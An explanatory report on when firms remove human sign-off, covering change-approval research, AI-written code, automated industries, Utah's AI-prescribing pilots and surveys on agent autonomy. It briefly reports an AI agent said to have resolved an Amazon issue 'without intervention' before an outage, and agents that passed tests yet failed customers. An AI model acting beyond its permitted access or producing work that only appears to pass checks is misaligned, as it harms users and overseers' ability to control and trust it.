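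The research firm Forrester found a similar split in *The New Change Management*. Effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with better availability, meaning that systems were running more of the time. Sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, had no correlation with availability, business results or the change failure rate. Forrester also objects to people citing *Accelerate* as proof that companies don't need a change process, since the book compares centralised with decentralised approval.

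### Why the correlations may mislead

Companies often add approvals because their systems keep failing, a habit that DORA's guide describes and advises against. This habit makes DORA's own correlation harder to interpret. A company where 20% of releases fail might set up an approval board and see the rate fall to 15%, the average among companies without boards. A survey would then find no relation between boards and failures, even though the board had prevented a quarter of that company's failures.

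The link between approval boards and slow delivery has a similar weakness. A bank with 40-year-old systems will release software slowly whatever its approval process, and it is also likely to have an approval board. More than 90% of the firms in the FCA's review still relied on old technology. Some of the delay must still come from the approval process itself, because a change that needs approval at a fortnightly meeting waits a week on average.

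The finding that outside approval slows work down is fairly reliable. The finding that it prevents no failures is much less reliable, though it is plausible, since a distant committee may not understand the code it is approving. Nobody in these studies assigned approval boards at random, whereas Zalando did use random assignment when it blocked managers' discounts.

The research also provides little evidence against human review by someone close to the work. Compulsory review by a colleague is itself an approval gate, and DORA recommends enforcing it when a developer adds code to the project, partly because regulators often require someone other than the author to approve each change.

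The teams in *Accelerate* with no approval process delivered quickly, and they are the closest thing to a test of removing review. But a person wrote each of their changes and presumably understood it, whereas no person has looked at a change that an AI agent writes and nobody reviews.

### When AI writes the code

DORA's 2024 survey estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the speed measures and a 7.2% rise in instability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, heavier AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with higher instability. All of the 2025 effects were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

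DORA tested whether instability did less harm where people used more AI, as it might if AI made failures quicker to fix. It found no evidence that it did, and instability still went with worse products and more burnout.

A firm can't use these surveys to decide whether to require sign-off for AI-written changes. DORA's measure of AI adoption covers how often people turn to AI, how much they rely on it and how far they trust its output, but not whether anyone checked the code. In the 2025 survey, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in "agent mode", where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. The results are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which often carry out whole tasks.

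DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) suggests that AI produces code faster than existing tests and manual review gates can handle. It also describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking AI code that closely resembles correct code. DORA expects the extra instability to be temporary, a part of learning to use AI. This forecast is based on the 2025 survey, and by then the problem had appeared two years in a row.

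*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) gives the forecast some support. This newsletter from CircleCI, a company that sells software for testing code automatically, draws on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. The success rate of runs on the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were repairing faults sooner. But METR's study showed that code that passes automated tests is often still not good enough to use.

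Most of the teams in CircleCI's data were not delivering faster, because reviewing and combining changes had become the bottleneck. Similarly, Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* cites the company's own data, in which developers using AI merged 98% more changes while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the programming-tool maker JetBrains in which teams complain of pressure on reviews. Faros AI and JetBrains both sell to software developers.

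Even review by colleagues, DORA's preferred alternative to approval boards, may now be too slow. The summary of *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk by DORA's lead (Harvey, 2026), describes code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders must move beyond. If a team spends 50 hours a month reviewing 100 changes and AI doubles the number of changes, it has to find another 50 hours, let a queue build up, or cut each review from 30 minutes to 15. Shorter reviews would keep the approval gate but probably catch fewer errors.

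### What a gate could be worth

DORA's 2026 report includes invented figures for estimating the return on AI, which can also show how much an approval gate might save. In this example, an hour of downtime costs $100,000 and a failed release takes four hours to fix, so each failure costs $400,000. AI raises the change fail rate from 5% to 6%. A gate that brought it back to 5% would save an average of $4,000 per release.

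Another example in the report is a company with $100 million in revenue, where each new feature has a one-in-three chance of raising revenue by 0.5%. The average feature is therefore worth about $165,000 a year, or $450 a day. If each release contains one feature, the gate loses money once it delays releases by more than about nine days, even before counting anyone's time.

With these figures, the firm keeps most of the $4,000 if a colleague reads the change on the same day. A board that meets monthly delays the average release by about 15 days, which costs almost $7,000, so the firm loses money even if the board catches the same faults. The calculation counts revenue as profit, and the limit would be different for a firm with less costly failures or less valuable features.

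### Sign-off for AI-assisted changes

Amazon is the best-documented case of a company tightening approval after problems involving AI, though it disputes much of the story. In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon blamed the engineer's access permissions, which were broader than expected, and called the event extremely limited.

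Amazon nevertheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. During one outage, customers could not check out or see prices. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says the rule applied to junior and mid-level engineers.

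Amazon told Fortune that reports of new approval requirements were inaccurate. It said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The Financial Times reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

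If Amazon's account is right, a rule requiring sign-off only for AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI. A rule based on how much damage a change could do would have been more likely to catch it. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, Amazon also took this second approach, tightening controls for 90 days on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV quotes Treadwell describing the aim as "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the business.

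None of these accounts compares outages before and after the new controls. Even if outages fell, that would be weak evidence that the controls worked, because a company that acts after a few unusually bad months can expect the next few to be better anyway.

Examples of companies dropping sign-off are harder to find. In the talk *Automated Change Management* (Paul, 2022), an executive director at Morgan Stanley describes how the bank used data from the development process to assess the risk of each change, so that software could approve changes automatically. According to the talk's summary, delivery improved and risk fell. This is the bank's own account, from before AI agents wrote much code, so people had written the changes.

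Spotify has concentrated on making mistakes easier to find and undo. Its developers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month with the help of AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company changed its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollback (returning to an earlier version). Rollback reduces L, the loss from each error, without delaying good changes. It works well for a broken playlist page, but it can't retrieve a payment already sent to the wrong account.

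## Industries where unreviewed decisions became normal

For decades, software has approved card payments, matched share trades, sold advertising space and decided on loans, mostly without anyone checking individual cases. The remaining staff set limits, handle exceptions and check samples. More recently, driverless taxis have begun operating without human review of each decision. There is good evidence on their safety but much weaker evidence on their profitability.

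This section covers industries where automation lasted. They are useful for understanding how automation succeeds, but not for estimating how often, because they leave out the firms that tried it and gave up.

### Card payments

In the 1960s, a shop taking a large card payment had to phone for approval and wait while a clerk looked up the customer's account. The network that became Visa launched a computerised approval system in 1973. As shops got electronic terminals, ordinary purchases no longer needed a phone call or a check by a clerk.

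When a customer pays by card, software checks more than 500 features of the payment for signs of fraud in about a millisecond, according to Visa. The customer's bank receives the risk score, and its own software approves or declines the payment. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 257.5 billion transactions in a year, or about 8,200 a second. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would require about 82,000 people working at all times.

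Even with enough staff, checking every card payment by hand would lose money. At $24 an hour, a ten-second review costs 6.7 cents. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, put worldwide card fraud in 2023 at about 6.6 cents per $100 spent, or 3.3 cents on a $50 payment. Reviewing a payment of that size would cost about twice as much as it saved, even if reviewers caught all the fraud and never blocked a genuine payment.

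In 2019 Visa estimated that its scoring had prevented about $25 billion in fraud. Visa sells the system, and its estimate depends on a guess about how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent.

People still handle the unusual cases. Axios' *Minute by minute*, a Visa-sponsored article, describes a centre where staff watch for fraud around the clock and experts investigate complex attacks. The centre blocks more than 500,000 payments a day, most of them in under a second, so most of those decisions must be automated too. Banks also rely on customers to do some of the checking. A cardholder who answers a "was this you?" text is reviewing the machine's decision, which costs the bank almost nothing.

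### Electronic trading

Traders on exchange floors used to agree on each trade by voice or hand signal. Toronto's stock exchange began matching some orders by computer in 1977, and most large exchanges followed over the next three decades. Meanwhile, trading firms wrote software to decide which orders to send, so many trades now involve no human decision on either side.

Some of this trading is too fast for anyone to review, since a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) examined trading in the shares of London's 100 largest listed companies. Several firms raced to trade each share at the same price about once a minute, and a race typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

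The best evidence of a benefit concerns investors. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated the posting of its price quotes, starting on different dates for different shares. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this staggered start and found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies, with no clear effect for small ones. A narrower gap saves investors money, but it also reduces what a trading firm earns on each trade.

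Most of the evidence on how the firms themselves fared comes from their own reports. Virtu, a high-speed trading firm, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of its previous 1,238 trading days. Even a record this strong can't rule out a rare large loss like the one that ruined its rival Knight Capital in 2012.

Staff decide how much money each trading program may risk, watch the totals and switch programs off. American regulators made part of this compulsory in 2010 with the market-access rule, which requires a broker that connects to an exchange to have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes. The checks must cover orders that clients send through the broker's connection as well as the broker's own.

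### Advertising auctions

Salespeople negotiated most of the first web advertising deals in the mid-1990s. The search engine GoTo.com began auctioning places in its results in 1998, and in 2002 Google started to rank advertisements by the bid and the expected number of clicks. Google now handles more than five trillion searches a year. Each search that shows advertisements needs its own auction, which finishes before the page loads.

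In a simplified version, the software multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the estimated chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 with a 5% chance and another bids $3 with a 2% chance. The first bid is worth 10 cents each time the advertisement appears and the second is worth 6 cents, so the lower bidder wins. It pays $1.20 if somebody clicks, because a $1.20 bid with a 5% chance is also worth 6 cents.

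A minute of a salesperson's time at $24 an hour costs 40 cents, several times what either bid is worth. The auction therefore makes it possible to sell ad space worth too little to justify any human attention. The gain is hard to measure because nobody has compared today's auctions with a sales team. Ostrovsky and Schwarz's *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* reports a large experiment at Yahoo in which better minimum prices raised revenue, but the experiment only compared automated auctions with each other.

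Google's recent growth is even weaker evidence. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% and the cost per click rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures reflect demand for advertising as much as the way Google sells it.

Advertisers still choose their budgets and maximum bids, although many now let Google's software set the individual bids. Platform staff write the rules for advertising content and handle disputes, and salespeople still negotiate the largest campaigns.

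### Consumer loans and mortgages

Lenders used credit scores to decide on applications for credit cards and other small loans well before they relied on software for mortgages. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, both launched software that could assess an application in minutes.

Lenders can now make small loans with no staff involved. Upstart, an American online lender, reported that it fully automated about nine in ten of its loans in 2024. Staff usually review mortgages selectively. Software recommends approval for the stronger applications and refers the rest to an underwriter, though staff may still check income documents or the property's value on a loan recommended for approval. Lenders also re-examine a sample of completed loans.

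Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) found in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* that Freddie Mac's software predicted default better than underwriters did and would have approved more applicants. The three researchers were assessing their employer's product. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, by Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019), found that lenders with highly automated online applications processed them about 20% faster than other lenders, without more defaults. But those lenders chose to automate and may have been better run in other ways. The car-loan trial, in which software's decisions earned more than underwriters' decisions, remains the stronger evidence on profit.

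### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It is the largest such service in the United States, and the only one there that publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of the miles that Waymo's driverless cars drove from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial bumps, while people often don't, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only the 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

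Waymo's advantage over human drivers ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, its crash rate was 4% higher than theirs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the cars did not use freeways during the study and often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo's own newer and larger analysis covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and finds 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

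Neither analysis shows whether a safety driver would prevent more crashes. The IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated cars tend to lose focus, much as reviewers do in offices.

Waymo's remote staff do not watch its cars continuously. A car requests their advice when its software is uncertain, and it can reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), while a team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

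*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. If that rate holds, Waymo will need more remote help as its cars drive more miles, including miles without a rider, which made up 47.9% of the total that quarter.

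Removing the driver has not yet made Waymo profitable. Alphabet, which owns Google and Waymo, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller ventures. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives their combined revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $372 million and their operating loss as $2.05 billion. Employing a $24-an-hour driver in each of 3,000 cars, day and night, would cost about $160 million a quarter. Even this generous estimate of the wages saved is much smaller than the loss, although much of the spending is for expansion.

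Two Chinese companies report better results for individual cars. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone, Targets Tripling Fleet Next Year* reports Pony.ai's claim that its newest taxis broke even across Guangzhou two weeks after their commercial launch, with 23 orders per car per day. Caixin Global (2025) reports a similar claim by Baidu for Wuhan. Break-even calculations per car normally exclude the cost of developing the technology, and two weeks is too short to include many serious crashes.

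One bad crash can change the outcome for a whole company. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying, among other reasons, that the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

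### What kept these systems going

Five conditions seem to have helped unreviewed decisions become normal: fast and clear feedback, small losses, reversible decisions, automatic limits, and agreed rules on who pays for mistakes. The industries meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | When errors show | Ways to undo a decision | Limits and halts | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card payments** | Days to months | Refund or chargeback | Card limits, fraud blocks | Bank or shop |
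| **Electronic trading** | Seconds to days | Opposite trade; rarely, cancellation | Order limits, trading pauses | Firm that placed the order |
| **Advertising auctions** | Seconds for clicks, much longer for sales | Stop the campaign | Budgets, maximum bids | Advertiser |
| **Loans** | Months to years | Seldom possible | Loan-size and debt limits | Lender or loan buyer |
| **Driverless taxis** | Usually at once | None after an injury | Car stops, company suspends service | Operator |

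A firm can keep automating decisions without good feedback, but it may not know that it is losing money. eBay bought search advertising automatically and could see which clicks led to purchases. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay switched off its general search advertisements in randomly chosen parts of the United States, sales barely fell, because most of the people who clicked would have bought anyway. eBay lost an estimated 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these advertisements, though the margin of error runs from 3 cents to $1.24.

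YouTube brought back human review for some of its advertising when a single mistake became expensive. In 2017, large companies stopped advertising on the platform after finding their ads beside extremist videos. Each showing of an ad had cost very little, but the damage to a brand could be large. In January 2018, YouTube announced that people would check the videos in its premium advertising package before ads ran on them. It left most other videos to software.

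Bank transfers are harder to reverse than card payments. A cardholder can ask for a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the shop, and the card network's rules determine who bears the loss. A British instant bank transfer reaches the other account in seconds, and a thief can move the money on straight away. Customers lost about £460 million in 2023 to scams that tricked them into sending transfers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Most transfers are still automatic, but banks may now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours so that staff can investigate.

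American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, when the market lacked adequate halts. The overall fall was too small to trigger the general emergency stop. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. Regulators responded by adding automatic pauses for individual shares, but they kept trading automated. Limits alone do not make such systems safe, since Knight Capital failed after the market-access rule took effect.

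Before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders could avoid losses on bad loans by selling them soon after making them. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared American loans with little paperwork on either side of a credit score of 620. Loans just above 620 were easier to sell, and they defaulted 10–25% more often than those just below, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. The paper concludes that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) disputes this, arguing that lenders had reasons to check more carefully below 620 whether or not they planned to sell.

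None of the five conditions seems strictly necessary. Lenders can wait years to find out whether a loan will be repaid, and a crash can cause expensive, permanent harm. Lenders can learn from years of past loans, and the interest they earn covers some defaults. Waymo relies on having far fewer crashes than human drivers. A firm that relies on a low error rate needs a lot of evidence that the rate is low.

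### Withdrawing review in stages in Utah

One way to gather that evidence is to remove review gradually. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| **First 100 patients** | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
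| **Up to 500 patients** | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| **After that** | Reviews a sample each week |

The pilot also limits the damage from a mistake. The AI can only choose from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. A patient who reacts badly can stop using a cream, so a doctor who spots a mistake the next day can still prevent much of the harm.

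The stages also make financial sense. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review costs $5, which uses up a month's fee.

The first two stages are too small to rule out rare harm. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free checks gives a likely upper limit on the error rate, which would be about 3% after 100 patients without a serious error and 0.6% after 500. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Some of the disagreements may have been matters of preference, so the figure does not measure how many prescriptions were unsafe.

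Weekly samples could also be slow to reveal a problem. If 1% of prescriptions contained a serious error and the doctor read 20 a week, the sample would include at least one in about 18% of weeks. On average, it would take five or six weeks to find the first. A firm copying this design should choose the sample size based on how long it can tolerate an undetected fault, and set a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage.

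It is also unclear which federal rules apply. Utah can suspend its own laws for a pilot, but Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the software is a medical device that needs federal approval and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe.

An earlier Utah pilot has moved more slowly. Doctronic's AI handles requests to renew existing prescriptions, and doctors were still reviewing its work after five months. It recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At that rate, without review, about nine of every 100 renewals the AI recommended would go through when a doctor would have questioned them.

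## What surveys and usage data say about AI agents' autonomy

Utah's pilots loosen review on a published schedule, but most firms set their own rules for when an AI agent needs a person's approval. The evidence on those rules comes mainly from surveys. The share of firms that let agents act without a person ranges from 1% to 70% across surveys, mostly because the questions differ. A firm whose agent can pay small refunds by itself but can't sign a contract could count as either cautious or bold, depending on the question.

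Usage data on agents reflect actual behaviour more closely than surveys do, but they cover fewer kinds of work. Hardly any of the evidence from either source connects autonomy to financial return.

### Approval rules from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, surveyed about 1,300 professionals. Most of their teams either limited agents to reading data or required a person's approval before an agent changed or deleted anything. Very few let agents read, change and delete data freely.

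A year later, leaders were still cautious. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Harvard Business Review*, reports on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by the magazine's research arm. It found that 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore uses. Only 9% of the organisations had fully deployed agents, which means many of these answers reflect expectations more than experience. At about the same time, Gartner (2025) found that 15% of IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

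Several surveys from 2026 suggest that firms have become much more willing to let AI act without human approval. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of IT and security decision-makers let AI take actions that "would have required human approval a year ago". In a survey by EY (2026) and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, 41% of leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organisations and sign contracts at 19%, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). In a survey of large companies described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half of managers said their teams' AI could act without routine review.

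But other recent surveys suggest that people still check most of what agents do. Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that only 13% of organisations rely entirely on fully autonomous agents. In Salesforce's *What 2,000 Leaders Told Us About Winning With Agentic AI*, just 1–2% of organisations with agents run them without human involvement.

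VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked firms several times whether they already release some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or are building towards doing so within a year. About two-thirds said yes in an earlier round described by Machine Learning Times. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share was 75% in July 2026 and 56% in August.

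Most of the fall could come from firms dropping plans for full automation rather than restoring human review. The August total included both the 32% of firms with autonomous agents that already allowed such changes and the 24% that were building towards them. But the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August figure is based on about 118 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and these respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. Different people also answered each month. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Among firms that test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent pass its tests and then fail a customer within the past year. This may have made firms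 more cautious, but Plumb notes that the survey does not show whether it caused the change.

### Why the figures disagree

The highest figure comes from Caylent, a cloud-computing consultancy. *Enterprise AI agents move into production* (RCPmag, 2026) reports that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems by themselves "under specific conditions", while 2% said no safeguards would be enough. Almost anyone can imagine conditions they would accept, so the figure is weak evidence of what firms allow today.

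| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gartner, mid-2025** | 360 IT application leaders | Considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no oversight | 15% | Gartner, a research firm |
| **Harvard Business Review, July 2025** | 603 business and technology leaders | Fully trust agents to run core processes alone | 6% | Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services |
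| **Dynatrace, 2026** | 919 leaders responsible for AI agents | Agents' decisions that a person verifies | 69% | Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software |
| **Salesforce, 2026** | More than 2,000 leaders | Run agents without any human involvement | 1–2% | Salesforce, which sells agents |
| **Caylent, 2026** | Enterprise leaders | Would let agents change live systems under some conditions | 98% | Caylent, a consultancy |
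| **VentureBeat, August 2026** | 140 readers and panel members | Allow some unreviewed changes to live systems, or plan to within a year | 56% of those with autonomous agents | VentureBeat, a news site |
| **Help Net Security report, October 2026** | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Let AI take actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% | Apparently Illumio, which sells security software |
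| **Vanson Bourne, November 2026** | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Have AI that acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI | Apparently Avanade, a consultancy |
| **EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026** | 1,754 business and government leaders | Let agents make or approve material decisions | 41% | EY, a consultancy |

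A retailer's agent might handle 10,000 refund requests a month. It pays 9,000 small refunds, averaging $20, without review, and an employee approves the other 1,000, which average $300. If staff also approved the small refunds a year ago, the retailer belongs in the 70% that have removed a sign-off, but not in Salesforce's 1–2%, because people still handle the large refunds. Its managers may well say they don't fully trust agents with core processes.

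People check only 10% of this retailer's decisions, but those account for about 63% of the money. Dynatrace's 69% could similarly overstate the share of all agent decisions that people verify. If Dynatrace averaged the leaders' estimates, a firm whose agents make a thousand decisions counts as much as one whose agents make ten million. Firms with huge numbers of decisions are the least able to check them all, so the actual share could be far below 69%.

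Many of the questions are also about whether something happens anywhere in the organisation. A respondent can answer yes to EY's question if one agent has authority over one kind of decision, and respondents may disagree about which decisions are "material". EconoTimes describes another EY poll, of 202 AI decision-makers at large American companies, in which 85% of those using agents said some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. Those companies could still carefully review nearly everything important, because the answer covers only some of their systems.

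The Vanson Bourne survey's five categories include older technology, such as predictive models and robotic process automation (software that follows fixed rules to do jobs like copying data between systems). Firms stopped checking many of these tools' decisions years ago, so the survey's result isn't mainly about AI agents.

In a March 2026 poll of technology companies, EY (2026) found that 52% of AI initiatives run by individual departments lacked formal approval or oversight. Approval here means permission to run the project, so a department without it could still check everything its agents produce.

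In the survey that Zorz describes, the same people gave different answers when the questions became more specific. 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About three in ten would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a live system with nobody checking its work, well below the 70% in the headline.

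A firm's rules may also differ from what its staff do. According to Pogorelec, 45% of respondents believe their staff use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable.

Most of the survey sponsors sell something that the findings help to promote. Dynatrace concludes that firms need better monitoring before they can expand their use of agents, and Salesforce recommends agents with a built-in handoff to staff. The numbers may be accurate, but a sponsor usually chooses the questions and which answers to publicise.

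### How people supervise agents in practice

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 306 survey responses they received in 2025, they kept the 86 about agents in live or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. The teams said they limit the steps because the problems are complex, agents' plans are unpredictable and long runs take too much time.

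Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so the margin of error is about 12 points. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through university events and professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates for all agents.

The person who steps in may be a customer rather than a reviewer, since about 40% of the agents mainly served external customers. If an AI support agent looks up an order in three steps and then waits for the customer's reply, it has stopped for a person, but no employee has checked its answer. The finding is better evidence that firms keep agents' tasks short than that staff review the agents' decisions.

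The interviews give more detail about review. At one company, an agent recommends fixes for system failures and engineers carry them out. Another company's agent can read information about live systems and write bug reports but can't change the systems. Two teams use selective review. A second AI model rates its confidence in each answer, and experts check the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample lets the firm estimate how many high-confidence answers are wrong. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed workflow, and that team did so in an isolated test environment.

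Usage records don't rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

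Users probably make many of their interruptions for reasons other than catching errors. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to supply information or a correction in about 3% of turns.

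The rise in auto-approval doesn't prove that individual users become more trusting. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February report averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been comfortable with it from the start. At the time, Claude Code also asked users to approve every action unless they changed a setting. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default, so newer figures would partly measure how many people keep the default.

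Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In its data, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and only about 0.1% of turns last 45 minutes or more. By contrast, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. A firm that let an agent do such work unreviewed would get a failure about half the time.

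Anthropic also analysed almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used Claude to classify each action from its context. This method sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit. Some companies may, however, review the finished work somewhere Anthropic can't see.

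A task is more likely to include an irreversible action than any single action is to be irreversible. If an agent takes 50 actions and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the task has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of tasks will be lower. Still, because one bad email can matter more than 49 harmless file edits, a firm deciding where to require approval should look at the share of tasks that include an irreversible action.

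People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. One possible reason is that users don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Another is that complex work comes from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before using it. A lawyer may need almost as long to check a contract written by an agent as to write one, so lawyers may not adopt the habits of software engineers.

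*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic finding that 77% of companies' use of its models through the programming interface is automation. Automation here means handing the model a task instead of working on it together. A person may still check the result, so the 77% does not necessarily contradict the 73%.

### Whether more autonomy goes with higher returns

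Two sources compare the results of different approval arrangements, and their findings differ. *A Leap of Trust* (2025), by the software review site G2, surveyed more than 1,000 business software buyers. About 34% let agents act before telling a person, who then makes any corrections. G2 compared this arrangement with what it calls "human-gated" work.

Median cost savings were 38% in both groups. The group that required human approval was twice as likely to report savings of 75% or more, and also reported larger speed gains after counting time spent on corrections. G2 says this is because approval builds enough trust for firms to use agents on a large scale, where the biggest savings are. It also notes that some mistakes, such as wrongly approving a mortgage, are expensive to repair.

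G2's definition of the human-gated group makes the comparison hard to use. It includes workflows where a person approves each action, but also those where an agent only has to stay within set limits. An agent that pays any invoice under $5,000 without approval could therefore count as human-gated. In the other group, people still review and correct results, so neither group isolates full automation. Buyers also estimated the savings themselves.

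Pereira and colleagues interviewed people behind 51 successful AI projects at 41 organisations. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI handled at least 80% of the work by itself and people reviewed only exceptions or a sample, compared with 30% where a person approved every output.

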